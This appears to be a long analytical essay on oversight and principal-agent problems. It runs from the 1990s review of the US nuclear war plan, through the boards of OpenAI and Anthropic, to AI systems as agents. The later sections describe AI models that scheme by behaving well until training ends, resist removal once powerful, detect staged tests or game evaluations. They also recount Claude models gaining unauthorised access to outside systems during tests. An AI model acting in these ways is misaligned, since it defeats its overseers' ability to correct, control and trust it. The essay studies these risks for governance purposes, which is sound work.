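Accounts differ on the details. *Rethinking Nuclear Policy*, which draws on a memoir by General Lee Butler, a later commander of SAC, gives the starting figure as 10,000, which would make the first cut 41% instead of 51%. Perkovich and Tannenwald say Miller's work began in the Reagan administration, before Cheney took office. Perkovich adds that one of Miller's colleagues, Gil Klinger, drew a circle with a fifty-mile radius around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it.

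### Why the numbers fell

The end of the Cold War is the obvious alternative explanation for these cuts. While the review awaited Cheney's final approval, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that the Pentagon was dropping well over 1,000, and perhaps more than 2,000, of about 8,500 targets. Around 1,000 of those dropped were in Eastern Europe, which was no longer hostile. On these figures, political change accounted for about half of the cuts or more.

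By January 1992 that share had fallen. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon had dropped more than a third of its targets since 1989. Only about 10% of the original targets were dropped because of the changes in Eastern Europe. The rest, at least 23%, were dropped because officials interpreted presidential guidance more realistically and took account of the wider effects of nuclear explosions, such as fallout. The first halving of the weapons also required no change in the plan's broad aims. So re-examining the plan seems to have mattered more than the end of the Cold War at this stage, though the later fall to 2,200 owed much to the Soviet collapse.

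The thaw probably made the findings much easier to accept. Defense budgets were shrinking, and a treaty was about to reduce the arsenal anyway. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the review, and a former senior military official told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for it, but Kaplan mainly credits Miller and Cheney. Neither account shows that the generals would have accepted the same findings in 1983.

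The three levers contributed less directly. Cheney's authority over SAC got Miller access, but earlier secretaries had the same authority and never learned what he did. Appointment helped once Butler, who had pushed for reform on the Joint Chiefs' staff, took over SAC and promised to examine every target and weapon. The staff had always found a target for every weapon that Congress bought, so cutting the budget would have made the plan smaller, but it would not have shown anyone which targets were pointless.

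Access does not guarantee control either. Starting in 2010, officials in the Obama administration spent four months going through the weapons and targets with General Robert Kehler, head of SAC's successor, Strategic Command. Kehler explained that a target needing two warheads for 90% certainty would need only one for 75%, and that the choice was theirs. They agreed that the country could safely reduce its deployed weapons from 1,550 to about 1,000. But the military would not publicly endorse the cut unless Russia matched it. Obama accepted that condition, and no cut followed. *Principals with Agency* (2022) uses this case to argue that civilians often defer to the military even when they have other experts to consult, probably because opposing military advice is politically risky.

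Overseers can also lose control after gaining it. After Miller's review, Strategic Command did its own studies of how many weapons it needed. One of them, completed in 1993, largely determined the outcome of the Pentagon's next nuclear review, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001).

### Did the planners disobey?

The history can also be read as showing that the planners obeyed. Eisenhower chose SAC, asked for a rigid plan and got one, and his adviser confirmed that the staff were following orders. McNamara asked for options, received five, and thanked the planners. He later said publicly that the United States needed only enough weapons to destroy a large part of the Soviet population and industry. But he told President Johnson privately that the United States would not use its weapons that way in a war, so planners who aimed mainly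 at military targets were following the real policy. Colby, in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, sees the search for flexibility as coming to fruition between the Nixon and Reagan administrations.

Weingast and Moran's test is whether conduct changes when the overseer's wishes change, and here the result is mixed. The plan's structure changed within about eighteen months of McNamara's arrival, but its destructiveness hardly changed for decades. Tannenwald believes that SAC ignored guidance on limited options, and Schlesinger's experience lends this some support. But the early documents fit a less dramatic explanation, which is that overseers set minimum levels of destruction and few maximums, and the planners used the freedom this left them. For SIOP-62, the guidance required at least a 75% chance of delivering a weapon to each target, and the planners averaged 85%. This complied with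 the guidance but required more weapons. An overseer who read only the guidance and a summary of the plan would have found little wrong.

An AI project would be harder to review than the war plan. The plan stayed on paper until a president ordered an attack, so Miller could take two years over it, and his team could correct a mistake by deleting a target. Staff training an AI model act every day, and may already have released or copied it by the time a reviewer understands what they did. Miller could ask why one site needed 69 warheads without being a weapons designer, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers whose meaning isn't plain even to the people who trained it. Eisenhower heard about the problem because the Navy had its own experts and something to lose. An AI company's board may have nobody comparable to rely on, since the staff who understand the project best usually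 want it to succeed.

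## Appointment power on the boards of AI companies

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the company's six directors. He understood the project and was willing to criticise how Sam Altman, the chief executive, ran it. In October 2025 he testified under oath, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of Sutskever's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and three outside directors dismissed Altman.

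### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had a very strong legal position. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. When the board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, a former outside director of OpenAI, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it. If Toner is right, the directors depended on Altman for information even though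 he was the person they most needed to check.

The dismissal began to fail over the weekend. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, wanted Altman back, and the directors replaced her on Sunday night. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research team. The same day, employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, including Murati and Sutskever himself.

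Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not oblige it to remove him. The new board commissioned the review and did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers weighed the evidence.

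As a result of the old board's action, Altman lost his seat on the board for about four months and had to undergo the review. But the old board did not get a different chief executive, which was why it had used its appointment power.

### When the staff can leave together

Dismissing the head of a government agency rarely carries this risk. When President Trump fired two FTC commissioners in 2025, neither they nor the commission's lawyers could take its legal powers to another employer. Researchers who leave an AI company can take their knowledge with them, and that knowledge is among the company's most valuable assets.

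One researcher's resignation is usually a nuisance that a company can absorb. The danger to the overseer is that each person's decision depends on what the others do. Suppose an engineer values a job at the company at 10 if all the other staff stay, and proportionately less as they leave. An ordinary job elsewhere is worth 3. The engineer will then leave only if more than 70% of the others are leaving. Now suppose a rival offers to hire the whole team, and a job there is worth 9 if everyone comes and proportionately less if fewer do. The engineer will leave if more than about 53% of the others go. (The figures are invented.)

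Both cases have two stable outcomes, in which either everybody stays or everybody leaves. Microsoft's offer made it easier for everybody to leave, and each employee could see from the letter that over 90% of the others were prepared to go.

Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and some of the signatories might have stayed. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. So the letter is weak evidence of what staff thought about the board's complaints, but better evidence that the board could count on little support from them.

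A board that is willing to lose the project can ignore such a threat. According to the letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres it used. If OpenAI had collapsed, its staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, and the nonprofit's directors would have lost their authority over it.

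### Did the board explain itself badly?

On another view, the board failed because it handled the dismissal poorly. It gave staff only a vague phrase as an explanation and, according to the letter, no written evidence. The directors had warned almost nobody in advance, and the review's summary criticised them for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Much of his memo relied on what others had told him, and he said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

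The directors may have said so little because much of their evidence came from executives who still worked at the company and would have had to face Altman if he returned. But a board that can't reveal its reasons has to rely on its staff's trust, and few of OpenAI's staff knew the outside directors well.

Both accounts are probably partly right. In the example above, suppose a good explanation from the board would persuade some engineers to stay whatever the others did. If the rest had only ordinary job offers, the board would need to persuade 30% of the staff to prevent a collapse. If a rival offered to take the whole team, the board would need to persuade about 47%. A better explanation might therefore have been enough without Microsoft's offer but not with it.

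Later events do not settle the question. Altman kept his job after Toner's interview and Sutskever's testimony, but by then the staff had already backed him and the directors who had objected were gone. A fair test would require a board to present good evidence on the first day, and no board of a leading AI company has done so.

Before dismissing a chief executive, other boards can collect first-hand evidence, find a successor whom the staff respect and talk to the company's main backers. Each step also gives the chief executive more time to hear about the plan and organise against it.

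### Who oversees OpenAI now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that oversees the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business under an agreement with California's attorney general. The Foundation therefore kept its formal power of appointment after the restructuring.

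The effect of appointment power depends largely on who holds it. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and many of them also sit on the board of the business. If the business's directors neglected safety, those who serve on both boards might have to remove themselves from the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

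The Safety and Security Committee is more independent. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, has no seat on the business's board. Christiano, who joined the committee in September, can attend that board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Both can question engineers about the details of their work, which few company directors could do.

The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An overseer worried about losing its staff can use this power more easily than dismissal, because halting one release leaves the chief executive and the team in place and gives employees less reason to revolt. Similarly, Congress could ban one FTC rule without closing the agency.

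But OpenAI can release a model without the committee's consent unless the committee steps in to stop it. An internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. If the committee knows too little to object, the model is released. Requiring the committee's approval would put the burden on management to inform it, although an uninformed committee might approve the release anyway, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

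Fortune (2026) reports a warning that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The Foundation's directors would then have to decide how hard to defend their powers against a company that many of them also help to run.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, designed their company so that outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, would choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares that let the trustees elect more of the board over time.

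The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the sale on the 20th. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
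| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | The public, among others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares the company issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warns them in its filing that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Investors who dislike a costly safety decision therefore can't replace the directors who made it.

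The Trust's majority is a majority of authorised seats. In early October 2026 it had chosen only three of the board's six sitting directors, because its fourth seat had been empty since May. Under the company's rules at the time, loops explains, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the founders, would have decided the matter under that rule. The Trust could have prevented this by filling its empty seat.

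### Who chooses the trustees, and what they know

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

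Trustees serve one-year terms. A Federal Reserve governor can defy a president for up to fourteen years, but a trustee who displeases the other trustees may lose the seat within months. Short terms make it easier to correct a bad choice, but they also make it harder for one stubborn trustee to hold out, which is when independence would matter most.

In the filing, Anthropic describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national-security think tank. Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs held four of the five places in late October. All four have run or advised large institutions, but none made a career in machine learning. Christiano, who did make his career in that field, was one of the first trustees and now serves on OpenAI's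 side. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

That may be enough for choosing directors, since judging a person differs from judging an experiment. But the directors the trustees have chosen are not AI researchers either. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a company tests a dangerous product before selling it, but neither he nor Liddell could easily tell whether a research team had chosen the right test for a new model. The committee therefore needs technical advice from someone whose career doesn't depend on management.

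Management also has a say in who oversees it. Because the Trust controls most board seats, stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees can ignore the committee's suggestions if they have candidates of their own, but otherwise they are choosing from a list that management helped draw up, like the board that chose freely from its staff's shortlist.

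The trustees receive advance notice of certain actions, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This is valuable because the Trust's directors can still try to prevent the action. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that the filing denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, so they have to act through directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

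They may also find it hard to judge the company by its results. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) defines success under five headings, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and assesses the company's progress on each. The Trust contributes a closing commentary of about two pages. An overseer who relies on such a report lets the company choose the measures. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when providing that benefit becomes costly.

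The Trust has not publicly removed a director against management's wishes. It may have had no reason to, or management may already avoid what the trustees would object to. The lack of a public removal doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same is true of a congressional committee that holds no hearings.

### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, before the public offering, Fortune discussed an academic paper that judges Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's. Fortune wrote that a key difference between the two was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. The company's certificate provided another way, converting the Trust's shares into ordinary ones, but this required the trustees' consent.

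The offering changed whose agreement matters. Mowshowitz reads the October version of the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. Stokel-Walker stresses that any change needs substantial agreement among several parties, so the founders can't make one alone.

This gives the Trust better protection against investors but less against the people it oversees. The new arrangement is an improvement if shareholders demand profits at the expense of safety, since the founders and employees stand in the way. But if the founders make a reckless decision and their staff support them, the same people could remove the Trust's check on them. At OpenAI, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive, and they had to threaten to quit to do so. Employees with a vote could support a chief executive without risking their jobs.

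Anthropic's employees might behave differently from OpenAI's, because many joined for the company's mission and could side with the trustees. The founders might also disagree with each other. If most of them can't agree on how to cast their special vote, it follows the public's votes, which gives ordinary investors influence again.

The balance should shift towards the Trust as the founders leave. The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups, elected in different years for three-year terms, so someone who won every contested seat at one annual meeting would have to wait for another to replace most of the board. But if AI advances as quickly as Anthropic expects, the most serious decisions may come while the founders are still there, when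 the Trust is easiest to overrule.

The company has also planned for the Trust's share to disappear. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, no independent body would be choosing most of those directors.

### A project with several governments in charge

Suppose several governments build an advanced AI system together, and only about fifty engineers know how to train it. The governments may be unable to agree on whom to dismiss, for the reasons Hammond and Knott gave. Even if they agree, they face a worse form of OpenAI's problem, because one of them may want to hire the engineers.

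In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, could offer the staff a place to continue their work because it already had the computers and a licence to the technology. A government in a joint project would have similar advantages. If it opposed a dismissal, it could invite the whole team to continue at a national laboratory. The members would therefore need to agree at the start that none of them would hire a dismissed team. They would also need to keep the model files and main computers where no single member could take them. Governments can bind themselves this way more easily than they can bind the engineers. California, for example, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

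The governments could also make the engineers easier to replace. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a bad project director would do the governments 30 units of harm, and each month without a working team would do 5. If a new team needs nine months to take over, dismissal does 45 units of harm, and the governments are better off keeping the director. A second team that follows the work closely might take over in four months, which reduces the harm to 20 and makes the threat of dismissal credible. Even if the governments never need the second team to take over, it can explain to them what the first is doing.

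Besides adding salaries, a second team means more people will know how to build the system, which makes leaks and imitations more likely. Because the two teams will work side by side, the second may also come to share the first's view of the governments' complaints. Recruiting some of the second team's members from elsewhere and letting them report directly to the governments would help.

Governments should not try to make it impossible for engineers to leave, because staff who can resign together can restrain a reckless overseer, who may be the greater danger. Their departure can slow the work, but it can also create another competitor, as it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. As governments hand more of the engineers' work to AI systems, a mass resignation will matter less to them, but they will depend more on being able to control those systems.

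## When the agent is an AI system

An AI company's board delegates to its staff, and the staff delegate much of their work to AI models, which write code, run experiments and check other models. The models are therefore agents too, and their overseers have the same three means of control in a different form.

| Lever | With human staff | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment (with removal) | Hire, promote or dismiss someone | Train a model, choose which version to use, and halt it or withdraw it from use |
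| Budget | Grant or withhold money | Grant or withhold computing power and permissions, such as access to files, accounts or the internet |
| Outcome evaluation | Judge results and track record | Run tests and read records of what the model did in use |

Usually the staff use these controls and then tell the board what they did. If the staff do what the board wants in nine out of ten important matters, and the model independently does what the staff want equally often, both happen in only 81% of cases.

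Permissions can restrict a model more tightly than money restricts an agency, but the overseers have to know which permissions they have granted, as Congress knew how much money it had given the FTC. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a configuration error it was on the open internet.

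### What overseers gain

A board can't set a human candidate's aims, but a developer can try to train a model to have the aims the developer wants. In the process Ajeya Cotra describes in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the developer gives the model an example, scores its response, and slightly adjusts the connections inside it to make high scores more likely. A computer repeats this millions or billions of times.

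Scoring a model's work in training changes the model itself, and the change remains after the scoring stops. A bonus influences only an employee who wants the money, and only while the employer keeps paying. Training is therefore more like selecting an employee than disciplining one. If it succeeds, the model will behave well even when nobody is watching.

Developers can also put a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time. This wouldn't work with a human candidate, who would remember the earlier attempts. Even if the model never fails, the tests show only that failures are rare on similar tasks, but that is still more evidence than any employer has about a new chief executive.

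A model is also easier to stop than an agency. Congress needed two years to halt the FTC proceedings it most disliked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards in November 2026. The company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

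But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order to halt the model. If the staff take an hour to notice a problem, the model can keep acting for an hour and 35 seconds. Halting it doesn't undo what it has already done or stop a copy on someone else's machines.

Stopping a model can also set back the company that uses it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A long pause will be harder for a company that relies on models for most of its research, much as it would be hard for Congress to close an agency whose work it needs.

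### One choice, many copies

A developer that trains one good model can run thousands of copies of it, while an agency that finds one excellent inspector still has to recruit the next. But if the developer chooses the wrong model, the mistake affects every copy.

If an organisation recruits 100 people separately, and each has a 10% chance of having the wrong aims, it should expect about ten bad agents. If it instead makes 100 copies of one AI model that has the same 10% chance, the average is still ten, but either none of the copies will be bad or all of them will.

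Which is worse depends on what a bad agent can do. If harm requires half the agents to work together, separate recruitment is very safe, because the chance of getting 50 bad people is negligible, while the copies carry a 10% risk. If a single bad agent could cause an irreversible disaster, the copies are safer. They have a 90% chance of including no bad agent, and 100 separate recruits have a chance of about 0.003%. (The figures are invented, and real copies can behave differently when they receive different instructions.)

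### An agent that may not want the job

The threat of dismissal works only on an agent that wants to stay. In Maskin and Tirole's model, it can make even officials with the wrong aims behave well if δq > 1, where q is the feedback probability and δ is the value of staying in office relative to getting one's way now. An AI system draws no salary and may not care about keeping its post. If it doesn't, staying on is worth only the chance to get its way again later, so δ equals β, the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. Since β is less than 1 and q can't exceed 1, δq is less than 1, and the threat of withdrawing the system fails however good the feedback is.

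The result changes if the model expects more important decisions later. If getting its way next time is worth 20 times as much as getting its way now, and β is 0.9, then δ is 18. The model will behave well for now as long as its overseers have more than a one-in-18 chance (about 6%) of catching it, so even light monitoring would be enough.

A model that behaves well to gain more power will stop once it has that power, and until then it will behave just like a model with good aims. An agent that wants to keep its post also has a reason to prevent its overseers from removing it. So making models care about staying in use could strengthen the threat of removal while making removal harder.

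These calculations extend Maskin and Tirole's model well beyond the voters and officials it was meant for. They assume that an AI system has stable aims and plans ahead to achieve them, an assumption that researchers dispute.

### What the economics of agency can tell us

In 2019, an exchange began over whether theories about human agents apply to AI at all. Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems seek influence, game whatever standard people use to judge them, and eventually leave people unable to regain control. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this fear did not fit the large economic literature on agents who fail the people they work for.

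That literature often measures the problem by *agency rents*, the extra that an agent earns because the overseer can't see everything it knows and does. For example, a project succeeds 80% of the time if a worker makes an effort that costs him 10, and 40% of the time if he doesn't. The employer sees only the result and can't fine him. A bonus w for success will motivate him if

0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.4w,

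so w must be at least 25. He then earns 20 on average for effort that costs him 10, and the other 10 is his rent. The employer has lost something, but far from everything.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that human agents do completely betray the people they work for "when they can get away with it". Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish an AI system. In the example, the rent is 10 only because the worker can't steal the whole project. If he could, and no court could make him return it, a bonus of 25 would hardly matter.

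Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson gave a more detailed assessment in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They think the theory supports the modest claim that AI agents could earn some rents when their interests differ from ours and we monitor them imperfectly. Models of agency are also the best available way to estimate how large those rents might be.

They don't think this economic research can settle whether AI systems might take control. Economists rarely model an agent more intelligent than its overseer, and they usually assume that somebody will enforce contracts and that the agent works for pay. Small changes to their assumptions can also change their conclusions. For instance, Maskin and Tirole's result that feedback can make every official behave well before the vote fails if new officials keep arriving. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure,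 because much of what people fear from AI would not appear as an overpaid agent.

This seems right, and it affects Hanson's side as much as Christiano's. If economists have hardly studied agents that are much more capable than their overseers, the lack of takeovers in their models is weak evidence that takeovers won't happen.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a stronger case for the theory. It points out that some newer terms for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, such as "deferred subversion", describe behaviour that economists had already defined in mechanism design, the study of rules for agents with private information. The overlap helps describe the problem, but the economists' remedies mostly depend on rewards that the agent values and penalties that somebody can impose, so each needs checking before anyone applies it to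 a model.

### The child who has to hire an adult

Cotra uses a story about an eight-year-old to illustrate the problem of choosing a very capable model. The child has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Without references or CVs, the child has to rely on interviews and trial periods.

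Some candidates are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or literally satisfies the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

Each of the child's obvious tests fails. If the child asks candidates to explain their plans, the best explanation may come from a Sycophant whose plan is terrible or a Schemer who doesn't intend to follow the plan described. If the child picks a candidate who would make the same decisions as the child, the company will be run on an eight-year-old's judgement. A trial period fails because Sycophants and Schemers both have a strong incentive to produce good results during it. By the time the child is old enough to recognise the mistake, the child may have lost the money and the power to dismiss anyone.

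The child stands for people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training. To show how training can produce the wrong aim without anyone noticing, Cotra imagines a model learning to recognise invented objects called thneebs, which are all red and all the same shape. Most people would expect a blue object of that shape to be a thneeb, but a neural network would more likely choose a red object of a different shape, because it has learned the colour. The shape rule and the colour rule both fit every training example, so they are observationally equivalent during training.

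Powerful models could go wrong in the same way, with more serious consequences. A Sycophant model that earns approval by making its customers money might invest their savings in Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. A Schemer could arise if a model that designs drugs came to value understanding physics because that understanding had helped it do well. If it then realized that its trainers would change this aim once they noticed it, it would do exactly what they wanted until training ended.

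Better testing helps against Sycophants more than against Schemers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is a Saint, 30% that it is a Sycophant and 20% that it is a Schemer. It runs 20 tests, each of which has a 10% chance of exposing a Sycophant, and the model passes them all. The chance that it is a Sycophant falls to 5%. But a Schemer would have passed as easily as a Saint, so the chance that it is a Schemer rises from 20% to 27%.

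Cotra says the analogy is imperfect, and people disagree most about the starting figures. Some researchers expect advanced models to work from habit or pursue only narrow, short-term goals, and consider all three characters too human. They also expect that a model which learns to answer honestly when people can check will probably do the same when people can't, since honesty is the simplest rule that fits. More pessimistic researchers think long-term goals are a natural way to do well at complex tasks, and that training produces Schemers more easily than Saints. If the chance of a Schemer is one in a thousand, the child's problem is mostly competence.

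### The King Lear problem

In Shakespeare's play, King Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, names a difficulty after the play in *AI safety seems hard to measure*. An AI system may really behave well while people control it, but we can't tell from this how it will behave once it controls them.

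The King Lear problem can arise without anyone lying. Lear's daughters may have been lying all along, but an official who sincerely supports independent courts may change her mind when she becomes president and the courts start ruling against her. Karnofsky treats deception separately, as the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who seemed clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use.

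Overseers of human officials reduce this problem by granting power gradually. Someone who runs a small office well gets a larger one, and can lose it. The same approach works for AI as long as the overseer can take back the power it has granted. It doesn't work for the last step, when a model gets enough power to resist removal, because the model has never been in that position before. Developers can stage a fake opportunity to seize control, but they learn little if the model can detect that it is fake.

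### How far good training carries over

The King Lear problem is partly about *generalisation*, or whether what a model learned in one setting carries over to others. Researchers can't safely test the final step, but they can measure generalisation across smaller ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test based on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why.

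The most obvious method, training a model directly on cases that resembled the test, was the least effective. It raised the model's score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. A board that saw only the score would have thought the method had worked. Holmström's schools had the same problem, since a test stops measuring what pupils know when the people judged by it focus on the test itself.

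Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over better than others, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Together they suggest that selection by training is possible but unreliable, and depends on technical choices a director would not think to ask about. Neither provides much evidence about a model that is no longer accountable to anyone.

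### Why METR thought the risk was low

Boards and the public have to judge a model's aims from reports written mainly by the company that built it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of that summer, is among the most detailed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to its central argument, gives the report's length as 186 pages.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people intended. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If a model does try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic argues, safeguards would probably limit the damage. It assesses reversible and irreversible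 threats separately.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

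This should reassure a board less than the words "low risk" suggest. If a model is safe because it couldn't succeed in causing harm, the argument for its safety will stop holding as models improve, whereas a model that is safe because it has good aims may stay safe as it becomes more capable. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so a board may not know when the argument no longer holds.

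The doubt about methods matters as much. If a company reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high, a director who was 80% confident that the risk was low should be only 84% confident after reading a report of low risk.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR.

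By November the margin was narrower. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the two did not clearly agree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

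The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The evaluators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. More access would help an outside overseer but would not remove the need for expert judgement.

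### Could AI advisers close the gap?

The most promising way to deal with experts knowing more than their overseer is to give the overseer an expert of its own. An AI adviser can read everything the staff write and explain a technical dispute as many times as a director needs. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the board understood one proposal in five, had a skilled staff whose aims only half suited it, and could expect 56 out of a possible 100. If an adviser raised the board's understanding to three proposals in five and the staff worked as hard as before, the board could expect 78.

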